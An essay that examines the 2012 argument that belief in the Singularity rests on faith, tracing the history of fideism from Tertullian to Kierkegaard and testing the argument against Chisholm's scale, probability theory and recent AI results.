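# Fideism and the charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

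## What fideism means and who has been called a fideist

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that people who expect machines vastly more intelligent than humans within a century are fideists, meaning that they hold this belief on faith, without support from reason or observation. Their charge concerns the grounds for the belief, and they allowed that it may turn out to be true.

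The 2012 paper uses "the Singularity" to mean the appearance on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than human beings. Some other writers also use the word for a future in which people amplify their own minds and conquer ageing and disease. The route usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Eden and colleagues describe a runaway reaction in which each generation appears faster than the last.

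### The definition and the word

Fideism, from the Latin *fides* (faith), is the view that certain beliefs should rest on faith, not on reason or evidence. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga defined it as "exclusive or basic reliance upon faith alone, accompanied by a consequent disparagement of reason", chiefly in seeking philosophical or religious truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* entry adopts his wording.

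A religious believer need not be a fideist. Someone who believes in God because the argument from design persuades her is relying on reason, whether or not the argument is sound, and natural theology is a long tradition of such arguments. Fideists and sceptics both doubt that reason can reach the truth in question, but fideists think that faith can. Some fideists have nonetheless borrowed from the sceptics. In the sixteenth century, Catholic writers such as Montaigne used newly recovered Greek sceptical arguments against the Protestants. They argued that if reason cannot settle which church is right, it cannot justify leaving the old one, so Catholics should remain in it on faith.

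Most of the people now called fideists lived long before the word "fideism" existed. Carroll (2008), in *The traditions of fideism*, found its earliest use in a French Catholic periodical of September 1854, where the Abbé Robitaille applied it to the priest Félicité de Lamennais. Lamennais was a traditionalist, one of a group of Catholics who held that unaided human reason could reach no certain truth about God or morals, and who blamed trust in reason for the French Revolution. They relied instead on revelation handed down through Church tradition. From about 1880 their opponents, who wanted to revive Thomas Aquinas's view that faith and reason work together, made "fideism" a pejorative for this kind of thinking.

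Meanwhile, Eugène Ménégoz, a Lutheran theologian in Paris, used the word "fideism" in 1879 for the doctrine that faith saves people independently of their beliefs. He apparently thought he was coining the word. According to Carroll, he learned of the Catholic usage only some three decades later, at the time of the papal encyclical *Pascendi Dominici Gregis* (1907). Ménégoz and his colleague Auguste Sabatier wanted a Christianity compatible with Darwin and with historical criticism of the Bible, and they thought this was possible if doctrines were changing expressions of a constant religious feeling.

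That encyclical was the first to contain the word. The First Vatican Council of 1869–70 implicitly rejected the traditionalists' position, but its canons do not use the term "fideism", although many accounts say the council condemned it. Pius X used the term critically in 1907, and John Paul II warned of fideism's resurgence in *Fides et Ratio* (1998).

Carroll concludes that anyone who uses the word should say which tradition of use they mean. He adds that a loose definition, on which a fideist is anyone who thinks natural reason alone cannot establish religious truth, would cover the vast majority of religious thought. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) uses a narrower definition, the doctrine that one ought to believe certain momentous propositions despite having little or no evidence for them. This is a doctrine about how to believe. Someone who mistakes a bad argument for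 a good one has misjudged the evidence, which is different from holding that evidence is unnecessary.

### Tertullian

Lists of fideists often begin with Tertullian, a Christian writer in Roman North Africa around the year 200. He complained that the wisdom of the philosophers corrupts the truth and splits into quarrelling sects, and then asked, "What indeed has Athens to do with Jerusalem?" (translation from the Internet History Sourcebooks Project).

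Tertullian's other famous line, "I believe because it is absurd" (*credo quia absurdum*), occurs nowhere in his works, although the article *Faith* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still presents it as his. The Tertullian Project's *De carne Christi* page gives the real passage in Latin and in Ernest Evans's translation. In it, Tertullian is unashamed of the crucifixion of the Son of God "because it is shameful". He calls the death "immediately credible--because it is silly" (*credibile prorsus est, quia ineptum est*) and the resurrection "certain--because it is impossible". In seventeenth-century England the last clause became "I believe because it is impossible", and Voltaire later replaced "impossible" with "absurd". *Absurdities impossible to invent* points out that medieval critics had attacked Tertullian for his materialism and never presented him as the great irrationalist.

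Tertullian's genuine sentences are still strange, but they make more sense as part of his argument against Marcion, who taught that Christ only seemed to have a human body, since real flesh would be unworthy of God. Tertullian replied that God had deliberately chosen what the world finds foolish, and that without real flesh there could be no real death and no redemption. Eric Osborn's *Tertullian, First Theologian of the West* (1997) reads the paradox as a step in that argument. If God joined himself to a mortal man and nothing about the union looked unfitting, then either God was no longer God or the man was no longer a man. A true incarnation therefore has to look inept. Tertullian did not generalise the point, and on Osborn's reading most inept things are false. Osborn called him a "most improbable fideist".

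James Moffatt proposed another reading in *Aristotle and Tertullian* (1916), where he compared the passage with one in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle argues there, roughly, that people do not accept a wildly improbable story without strong grounds, so if they have accepted one, the grounds were probably strong. This argument is weak, since people have accepted many such stories without any grounds. But it treats the improbability as evidence, so someone who reasons this way is still relying on evidence.

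Osborn may have taken his defense of Tertullian too far. A reviewer of his book for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2000) agreed that it should end the view of Tertullian as an irrationalist, but complained that Osborn played down Tertullian's plain hostility to Greek philosophy and overlooked his awareness of the limits of reason. The reviewer seems right, since Tertullian could argue constantly and still think that philosophy alone would never lead to Christ. The word "faith" also poses a difficulty. Harrison (2024), in *Languages of Belief*, finds that for early Christians the Greek *pistis* concerned mainly trust and much less intellectual assent, so the modern question of whether faith or evidence should produce assent fits them poorly.

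### Pascal

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician, has a better claim to the label, at least at first sight. In the *Pensées* he defended Christians for offering no proofs of their religion, and he wrote that on the existence of God "Reason can determine nothing". In the Wager, which starts from this claim, he argued that God either exists or does not, and that a person who declines to choose has in effect chosen against him. Since the evidence cannot settle the question, Pascal proposed comparing what a person stands to win or lose by each choice.

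| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | Infinite gain | At most a finite loss, perhaps a finite gain |
| **Disbelieve** | Infinite loss | Finite gain |

Decision theorists compare such options by expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *a* and *b* be the finite payoffs of believing and disbelieving if he does not. The expected value of believing is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected value of disbelieving is *p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is negative infinity for any such *p*. The result is therefore the same whether *p* is one in a million or one in two.

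The Wager gives a practical reason to believe but no evidence, because nothing in this calculation raises *p*. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have an excellent reason to believe it, but you would know no more about the stars. Pascal saw that people can't believe on command, so he advised would-be believers to act as if they already believed, by attending Mass and taking holy water, until the belief grew.

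The standard objection to the Wager is that belief in any other god who might give an infinite reward also has infinite expected value, so the calculation cannot favour Catholicism over its rivals. The philosopher Jeff Jordan has replied that the Wager still gives a reason to reject atheism and agnosticism. But if there is a small chance that God gives honest doubters the same reward, unbelief has infinite expected value too.

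Pascal is hard to place in the dispute over the Singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Kierkegaard, William James and Wittgenstein as the four philosophers now most commonly associated with fideism. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), the abstract that grew into the 2012 chapter, instead lists him with Descartes and Leibniz as a believer who found fideism "little more than wishful, irrational thinking". The chapter repeats this list and adds William Paley. Yet a footnote in the chapter cites Pascal's Wager as a case of fideism "forced" by decision theory, in which someone decides to believe although the evidence is evenly balanced. The footnote then sets the subject aside.

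Pascal is a poor example to use in support of the charge of fideism. He is at most a doubtful case under Plantinga's definition, because he did not disparage reason and the Wager is itself a piece of reasoning. The 2012 definition is based on evidence, and under it a person persuaded by the Wager is a fideist.

### Kierkegaard

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) names only one fideist, the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855). It says that he even recommended believing contradictions, giving the example of Abraham, who had a duty not to kill his son Isaac and also a duty to kill him.

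The example comes from *Fear and Trembling* (1843), which Kierkegaard published under the pseudonym Johannes de silentio. In Genesis, God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham sets out to obey, but at the last moment a ram is sacrificed instead. Johannes does not let the reader find this edifying too quickly. By ordinary ethics Abraham is about to commit murder, and he cannot plead, as a king in a tragedy might, that the death will save his people. The paradox is that if Abraham is nevertheless the father of faith, one man's duty to God can stand higher than the ethical duties that bind everybody. Abraham also does more than resign himself to losing Isaac. HeKeeps believing, "by virtue of the absurd", that he will keep Isaac in this life, though no human calculation gives him any hope of it. Johannes admires Abraham but admits he cannot understand him.

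It is hard to find an outright contradiction here. Two opposed duties contradict each other only if we also assume that nobody can have both at once, and Johannes suggests that the duty to God suspends the ethical one. In the *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), another pseudonymous work, Kierkegaard has the believer hold fast to "objective uncertainty", as if afloat over 70,000 fathoms of water. On this view, proof would destroy faith because a person could accept a proved God with indifference. But the book also distinguishes the incomprehensible from nonsense, which a believer cannot believe against the understanding, because the understanding will recognize it as nonsense.

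Readers disagree about whether Kierkegaard was a fideist. J. L. Mackie called his leap of faith "a sort of intellectual Russian roulette", because someone who leaps without evidence could end up believing anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kierkegaard as putting faith first until it becomes "positively irrational", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that faith goes beyond reason without being unreasonable. The label partly fits, because he did think evidence was out of place in religion, where he believed what matters is how a person's life relates to what he believes. But he left scientific and historical questions to ordinary inquiry, which approaches the truth by degrees. A forecast about computers is a question of that sort, so his view of faith doesn't justify settling it by a leap.

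### Clifford's rule and James's reply

The opposing standard is evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified only to the extent that the believer's evidence supports it. In its most quoted statement, from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". His example is a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsound, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford holds that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had returned safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. The charge against believers in the Singularity likewise concerns whether their evidence justifies their belief, so it would still apply if the Singularity arrived.

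William James answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argued that people want both to find the truth and to avoid error, and that these aims can conflict, since a person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also gains no truths. Clifford's rule puts avoiding error first. James thought this preference expressed a passion, the fear of being wrong, which he considered no more justified than hope as a basis for belief.

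He did not conclude that people may believe what they like. His permission covers a choice between hypotheses only when it meets these conditions:

- It is *live*: each hypothesis is a real possibility in the mind of the person choosing.
- It is *forced*: the hypotheses exclude each other and leave no third course.
- It is *momentous*: the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high or the decision is irreversible.
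- The intellect cannot settle it on the evidence.

James uses friendship as an everyday example. Someone who waits for proof that others like him before showing them any warmth will never get it. James thought religion was similar for people who find it a live possibility, because an agnostic avoids error but, if religion is true, loses its benefits as surely as an atheist does. Unlike Pascal, who compared the rewards of belief and unbelief, James compared ways of pursuing truth, and he claimed only that belief in such a case is no less rational than doubt.

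John Hick called the result an "unrestricted license for wishful thinking". The last condition on the list meets his objection fairly well, since it rules out believing against the evidence. A more damaging objection is that belief comes in degrees. A person who thinks a hypothesis 30 per cent likely has neither accepted nor rejected it, and the choice no longer looks forced. John Bishop has replied that some choices concern the principles by which a person will judge evidence, and that a person either adopts such a framework or does not. That reply may defend James's argument about religion, but it gives little support to belief in the Singularity within a century, because anyone can assign that event a probability and revise it as machines improve or fail to improve.

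## The 2012 argument and its three standards for belief

Selmer Bringsjord worked in computer science and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. Alexander Bringsjord worked for a company in Troy, and Paul Bello worked for the US Office of Naval Research. Their chapter appears in the "Skepticism" section of Eden and colleagues' volume. Michael Anissimov and Vernor Vinge, who were more sympathetic to the Singularity, wrote short replies that follow the chapter. Vinge, a science fiction writer, had given the Singularity its name.

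The 2011 abstract was harsher than the 2012 chapter. In the abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord defined fideism as the view that one ought to believe certain things with no evidence, or even because hard evidence points the other way. They concluded that nobody should take belief in the Singularity seriously, except perhaps as "a religious view of the lowest order". In the chapter, they changed "no evidence" to "little or no evidence" and dropped the remark about the lowest order, but still doubted that fideists deserve a hearing in science and engineering.

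### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

To compare a prediction about computers with other kinds of belief, the authors described a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people who knew of it would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour, unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet observe, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, the Second Coming and the arrival in 2020 of aliens cleverer than most living Norwegians.

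"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" took this pattern from the miracles of the Christian creeds, above all the Resurrection. The paper drew a structural parallel and did not call the Singularity supernatural. Believers in the Resurrection hold that a momentous event happened which nobody today can witness, and believers in the Singularity hold that such an event is coming.

The comparison is fairly favorable to Christianity. "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic" says that most philosophers who defend Christian doctrines have accepted the burden of arguing for them, and it calls Richard Swinburne's case for the Incarnation "formidable". It criticizes believers in the Singularity for doing less.

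They also set a time limit, counting only the belief that the Singularity will come in less than a century. They considered this generous, since I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected the explosion between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2030. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that superintelligent machines would arrive "within centuries", which they thought too long to count as the foreseeable future.

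### Three standards on Chisholm's scale

The authors graded beliefs on a nine-step scale they took from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It runs from certainly false to certain, with "counterbalanced" in the middle. They needed only the upper half, because no rationalist or empiricist would accept a proposition from the lower half.

| Step | Meaning in the 2012 paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
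| **Certain** | Impossible to doubt | 1 = 1; "I exist" |
| **Evident** | Close to certain, usually through the senses | A coffee cup is in front of you |
| **Beyond reasonable doubt** | Roughly what an American jury needs to convict someone of murder | Jones is guilty |
| **Probable** | Better than even, but too weak for a conviction | Jones probably did it |
| **Counterbalanced** | The evidence is even, and a rational person would bet neither way | Any question on which such a person is agnostic |

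With this scale they defined three standards for believing in a weighty, unseen and temporally removed event:

- **Rationalism:** the belief needs a deductive argument in which every inference is formally valid and every premise is at least probable.
- **Empiricism:** the belief needs direct perception, by someone with normal senses, of the being or event itself. Valid deduction may extend it from there.
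- **Fideism:** one ought to hold the belief despite little or no evidence, which here means that every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Rationalism has a strong form, which requires premises that are certain, a moderate form, which requires evident ones, and a weak form, which requires only probable ones. The authors call themselves strong rationalists, which is startling because a strong rationalist born after 1918 apparently has no right to believe in the First World War. The war seems to be weighty, unseen and temporally removed, since almost nobody alive remembers it, and nobody can deduce that it happened from truths like 1 = 1 and "I exist". But the charge against believers in the Singularity doesn't depend on the strong standard, because the authors also let them try to meet the weak one.

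Chisholm's own definitions compare attitudes towards a proposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, a proposition is beyond reasonable doubt for a person if accepting it is more reasonable than withholding judgement. His lowest positive step, "some presumption in its favor", requires only that accepting the proposition is more reasonable than denying it. His example is the forecast that the Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now. Because the Pope is usually in Rome, accepting the forecast is more reasonable than denying it, but withholding judgement is more reasonable still. If "probable" in the 2012 paper corresponds to this step, weak rationalism lets people base a belief on premises about which Chisholm would have withheld judgement.

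### The argument and the elimination

The authors then applied these standards to what they considered the main serious argument for the Singularity, which is Good's reasoning in the form that Chalmers gave it. Chalmers used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In the 2012 version, the argument runs:

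1. There will be AI, created by humans.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, created by AI.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, created by AI+.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

The authors accepted that the argument is valid and disputed only its premises. They denied that any premise is certain, evident or beyond reasonable doubt, mainly because human minds might process information in ways that ordinary computers cannot. They also judged, from the state of AI in 2012, that not all three are even probable. If they were right, the argument does not meet the standard of any form of rationalism. Empiricism does not support the belief either, because nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine. That left fideism, the only other standard the authors recognised.

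The charge of fideism leaves open whether the Singularity will happen. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" compares the Singularity's believers to friends who assert religious doctrines without rational or empirical grounds. It describes such friends as relying on faith but does not call their beliefs false. By the same reasoning, a century without superintelligent machines would not prove the charge.

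The 2012 version omits the timeframes and conditions in Chalmers's original argument and adds the words about who creates what. Chalmers wrote that AI would come "before long", meaning within centuries, and that each later step would follow within decades. He also added "absent defeaters" throughout, where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Without timeframes, the 2012 argument cannot establish that anything will happen within a century, even if all its premises are true. Someone can also accept Chalmers's conclusion, that superintelligence will come within centuries unless something prevents it, without holding the belief under examination.

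### Mistakes and faith

The 2012 paper concludes that believers in the Singularity are fideists, but its three definitions are all rules about how people ought to form beliefs. To support that conclusion, the paper would have to show that these believers follow the fideist rule. It tries to show only that their argument fails the other two. A person can believe something because of bad evidence without believing it on faith, as when a juror convicts an innocent man because she trusted an unreliable witness.

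The 2012 paper assumes that the people in question have normal brains and can reason at the level of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "if". This excludes people who cannot follow a deduction, but not someone who follows it perfectly and overestimates how likely the premises are.

Other definitions of fideism fit Good even less well. On Plantinga's definition, a fideist disparages reason, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reformed Epistemology* describes fideism as the view that religious belief is not rational but that people have reasons of another kind for holding it. Good offered an argument for his view. The authors also accuse Alan Turing of the same "fatal sin" as believers in the Singularity, because he predicted in 1950 that machines would match human conversation by 2000 and, in their view, gave no adequate argument for it. Turing's date was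 wrong, but engineers often get dates wrong without holding any doctrine about faith.

The authors could answer that people's conduct sometimes shows that they follow a rule they don't profess. If a believer cannot answer an objection but goes on believing just as firmly, "faith" seems a fair word for what she is doing. This would be a good test, but the authors do not apply it to anyone in the chapter. Their evidence about how believers think comes from reading believers' writings and talking with them.

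Chalmers, for one, would do well on such a test. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries on his article. One of his arguments had been that since evolution produced intelligence, an artificial version of evolution could do it again. Critics objected that evolution may be too complex to imitate, and that intelligence may have arisen only by extraordinary luck. Chalmers agreed that these worries were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", as someone who thinks evidence matters would. Less careful enthusiasts may be different, and some may well be fideists, but that would need to be shown case by case.

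### Where forecasts fit

Many reasonable beliefs about the future, such as earthquake forecasts, involve neither perception nor proof. The 2012 paper includes a vast part of California falling into the Pacific after an earthquake in its list of temporally removed events. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) gave an official working group's estimate of a 72 per cent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043. The figure for the next 30 years is now 74 per cent, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It rose because more time has passed without a major earthquake, so stress has built up on the faults.

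Nobody can yet perceive an earthquake in 2040, so a forecast of one fails the empiricist standard. It isn't a deduction from known truths either. Seismologists use models to turn data about active faults into likelihoods, and they revise the results when the models improve. USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) describes one such revision. Once the model allowed a single earthquake to run along several faults, the estimated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the state within 30 years rose from about 4.7 to about 7 per cent.

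The paper could accommodate the forecast by rewriting it as a deduction. The first premise would be that the best model gives a 72 per cent chance of an earthquake, and the second that if the best model gives such a chance, the earthquake will happen. The conclusion follows, and the second premise is probable, so the forecast passes as weak rationalism. But the second premise now contains everything seismologists know about faults, and the deduction adds nothing to it.

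A believer in the Singularity can use the same device. Eden and colleagues describe an inductive "Argument from Acceleration", which extends the long acceleration of technology several decades into the future. The chapter remarks that faster hardware is not the same as greater intelligence, but doesn't otherwise address this argument. That leaves a gap in the elimination, because the chapter's definition of fideism requires *every* argument for the belief to fail. The Argument from Acceleration may be a bad one, but judging it requires checking how reliable such extrapolations have been, and a test for valid deduction or direct perception doesn't measure that.

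Earthquake forecasts are better supported than forecasts of the Singularity. Seismologists expect an earthquake of around magnitude 6.7 somewhere in California about once every six years, and they can check their models against a long record. In 2012, forecasters of an intelligence explosion had no past example to check theirs against. They could still have had some evidence, even if it was much weaker than the seismologists'.

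### Multiplying the premises

In another respect the framework is too easy on believers. The authors appeal to a "weakest-link principle", which holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. By that principle, an argument with three probable premises has a probable conclusion. Probability theory disagrees. If P(AI+ | AI) stands for the probability of AI+ given that there is AI, and the other terms work the same way, then:

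P(AI++) = P(AI) × P(AI+ | AI) × P(AI++ | AI+)

The probability of the conclusion is the product of the three factors because, on Chalmers's definitions, any machine that counts as AI++ also counts as AI+ and as AI. If each factor is 0.6, each step is probable, but the conclusion has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, three equal factors must each exceed the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79.

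| Probability of each step, given the one before | Probability of AI++ |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.216 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 |

The weakest-link principle can also rank two believers in the wrong order. A believer who assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of three steps reaches a conclusion with a probability of 0.216, while one who is certain of two steps and assigns 0.5 to the third reaches a conclusion with a probability of 0.5. Yet the principle classes the first as a weak rationalist and the second as a fideist, "timid" in the paper's terms.

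In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". If that means 0.55, superintelligence by that date is more likely than not only if each of the other two steps has a probability above 0.95 of also happening by then.

Philosophers of religion have argued about this kind of multiplication too. Plantinga objected that a historical case for Christian doctrine grows weaker with every step. He gave six steps probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he thought generous, and multiplied them to get 0.35. His target was Swinburne, whom the 2012 paper cites as an example of a weak rationalist. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, pointed out that a conclusion can be true by a route other than the one argued for, so the product is only a minimum. He also argued that a long argument can be strong if its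 steps fit together well. For example, someone who has checked 90 of 100 widgets and found them all red can be 90 per cent confident that the last ten are red too. This inference has ten steps, but each has a probability of more than 0.98.

Swinburne's point about other routes does little to support belief in the Singularity, because as Chalmers defines his terms, there cannot be AI++ without AI and AI+. The point helps slightly with the 2012 version, where humans might build AI++ without an AI+ to design it. The widget example is more useful to a believer. If engineers reach human-level AI by a method they can keep improving, as Chalmers argued they probably would, then the step from AI to AI+ deserves a probability much higher than 0.6. But the believer has to argue for these higher probabilities, and showing that each premise is probable is not enough.

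### Planning without believing

In his reply, also in Eden and colleagues, Vinge questioned whether standards like these suit the subject. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. Scientists do best when they combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but people who think about future technology can rarely do this. Vinge advised considering a variety of scenarios, then watching for risks, symptoms and benchmarks to use in further planning. He granted that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic", and he didn't mind. He wrote that without some of that spirit in entrepreneurs, there would be fewer failures, but many innovations would come late or never.

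This is good advice on planning but a weak defence of believers, because a planner who works with several scenarios need not believe in any of them. Vinge himself once gave a talk on what might happen if the Singularity did not come. His remark about entrepreneurs offers a practical reason for confidence but, like Pascal's Wager, adds no evidence that the belief is true.

Chalmers defended preparing for a singularity without asking readers to believe that one would occur. Among his commentators, Drew McDermott had said that people should instead spend their time on environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Daniel Dennett had said they should spend it on dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands free to think about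 the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

Someone who gives the Singularity a 1 per cent chance thinks it almost certainly won't happen, so she is not a believer, let alone a fideist. A 7 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in California is also far below counterbalanced, and a rational person would bet against it. Yet Field (2015), in *UCERF3*, expected the state's building codes, earthquake insurance and emergency plans to change in line with the forecast that includes this figure.

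The 2012 paper does not seem to object to preparing for the Singularity, since it praises Chalmers for his "level-headed cerebration" about how to manage it. Its charge is against people who are confident that the Singularity will arrive within a century. How much of that charge holds depends on whether the three premises are as weak as the paper claims.

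## The case against the premises, from 2012 to 2026

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) works down Chisholm's scale. Most of its reasons concern the first premise, that humans will create AI. They include a piece of mathematics, some observations of computers in 2012 and a demand for a definition, and the observations have aged by far the worst.

### Minds beyond the reach of computers

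A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and has unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but there are problems neither can solve. For example, no Turing machine can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that could, such as the infinite-time Turing machine, which can take infinitely many steps and then continue from the result. Selmer Bringsjord has long argued that human minds have powers of this kind, which he calls hypercomputation.

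The 2012 paper uses the idea to show that the first premise isn't certain. Its authors ask the reader to suppose three things:

1. Human minds have the power of infinite-time Turing machines.
2. AI has only the power of ordinary Turing machines.
3. The process of creating AI also stays within that limit.

If all three suppositions hold, AI can never match human minds. The authors take the three to be consistent with one another. If they are, the first premise can be denied without contradiction, so it does not follow from the axioms of logic and set theory.

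This shows only that the premise isn't a theorem, and hardly any claim about the world is one. Set theory doesn't imply that Denmark exists. It also doesn't imply "I exist", which the authors list among the certain truths, so a claim can fail this test and still be certain by their own standards. The first premise is still uncertain, but a believer need not deny that.

The authors then said that, by the same reasoning, the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt, because people who believe in hypercomputing minds might be right. They called this step "water-tight". But a consistent story is not enough to create reasonable doubt. A defence lawyer can always suggest that the defendant has a secret twin, but a sensible jury would not acquit without some evidence of the twin. The step therefore needs evidence that human minds hypercompute.

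Bringsjord finds his evidence mainly in mathematics. In the Mind Matters interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he pointed out that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, some of them far too large for any algorithm to process, whereas an algorithm has to be finite. But the mathematicians' reasoning is finite too. Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers takes about a page, and a computer can check it line by line. Bringsjord could answer that the hard part is inventing such proofs or choosing new axioms. He may be right, but then we would have to test machines to find out whether they can do it.

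In his reply to the chapter, Michael Anissimov asked what basis there was for thinking people more powerful than Turing machines. He wrote that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a collection of fuzzy algorithms, and that by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. He attributed the opposing view to human exceptionalism, the intuition that people have something special no machine could share, and compared it with the old belief that humans stood apart from the animals. This argument won't persuade Bringsjord, who denies that intelligence consists of algorithms, and attributing his view to human exceptionalism doesn't show that it is wrong.

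Anissimov was right, though, about which side must supply the evidence. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his half of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, William Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems, including telling which programs stop, but none about cognition has won general acceptance.

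Chalmers had to answer a stronger version of the argument. In a companion paper, a commentary on Chalmers's 2010 article, Bringsjord argued that machines at the Turing level can never create machines above it, so AI could never lead to AI++. He added that humans are above that level and AI is stuck at it. Chalmers gave four replies:

- Intelligence is not the same thing as computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, a machine can be far more intelligent than they are without leaving it.
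- The theorem about what machines can create covers only a machine working from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes beyond the Turing level, a machine that can manipulate them might assemble a more powerful machine out of them.
- There is little reason to think that humans are above the Turing level. Chalmers thinks that the arguments for this from Gödel's theorems fail.
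- If humans are above it, some natural process presumably puts them there, and engineers could use the same process.

Together these replies leave Bringsjord very little room. Either human minds are ordinary computers, and the theorem is no obstacle to surpassing them, or they exploit some unknown physics that engineers may also exploit. Someone who thinks the mind isn't physical can reject both options, and Bringsjord leans that way in the interview, borrowing Descartes's argument that if a thought were physical, you could cut it in half. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) even ascribes to language models that keep evolving more computational power than a Turing machine has. However, the paper describes its work as "pre-formal", and Chalmers's replies don't depend on it.

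### Toddlers and beginners' programs

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" treats evident propositions as mostly ones that people can perceive to be true. It asks what anyone could perceive in 2012 that suggested human-level AI was coming, and answers "Nothing". It says that a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine. It adds that programming should suit computers perfectly, yet no computer could write a program to compute a function on the whole numbers from its mathematical definition, even when the function came from an introductory class.

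The programming example puzzled Vinge, who thought that the software of 2012 could probably do the task about as well as people. He also remarked that people call a milestone trivial only after a machine has passed it. The task as worded covers an "arbitrary" function, which no machine could manage because some functions have no program. Human programmers can't write those programs either, so the student exercises are the fair test.

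Neither observation holds any longer. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, and performance dropped sharply without the persona.

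In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord said that a chatbot could fool Einstein for ten seconds, so the test means nothing unless it lasts a long time and allows any judge. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, partly met these conditions. They ran the test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because Finnish is scarcer in training data than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on style, since they tended to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

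There were only thirty-six judges, and they asked about five questions each, so a panel of experts might well do better. Speech is also harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the English speech of an older system, GPT-4o, to be human 26 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for real speakers. But a toddler's advantage over machines in 2012 was in understanding and using language, and that advantage has gone. These results refute the claim that there is nothing to see, but not Bringsjord's whole outlook, since he conceded in 1992 that machines would one day pass the Turing test, though he gave no date.

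The change is even greater in programming. Chatbots now routinely write the programs assigned in introductory courses. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Claude was translating about 535,000 lines of existing code, which served as a detailed specification, rather than inventing a new program, but the work was still far beyond a mediocre novice.

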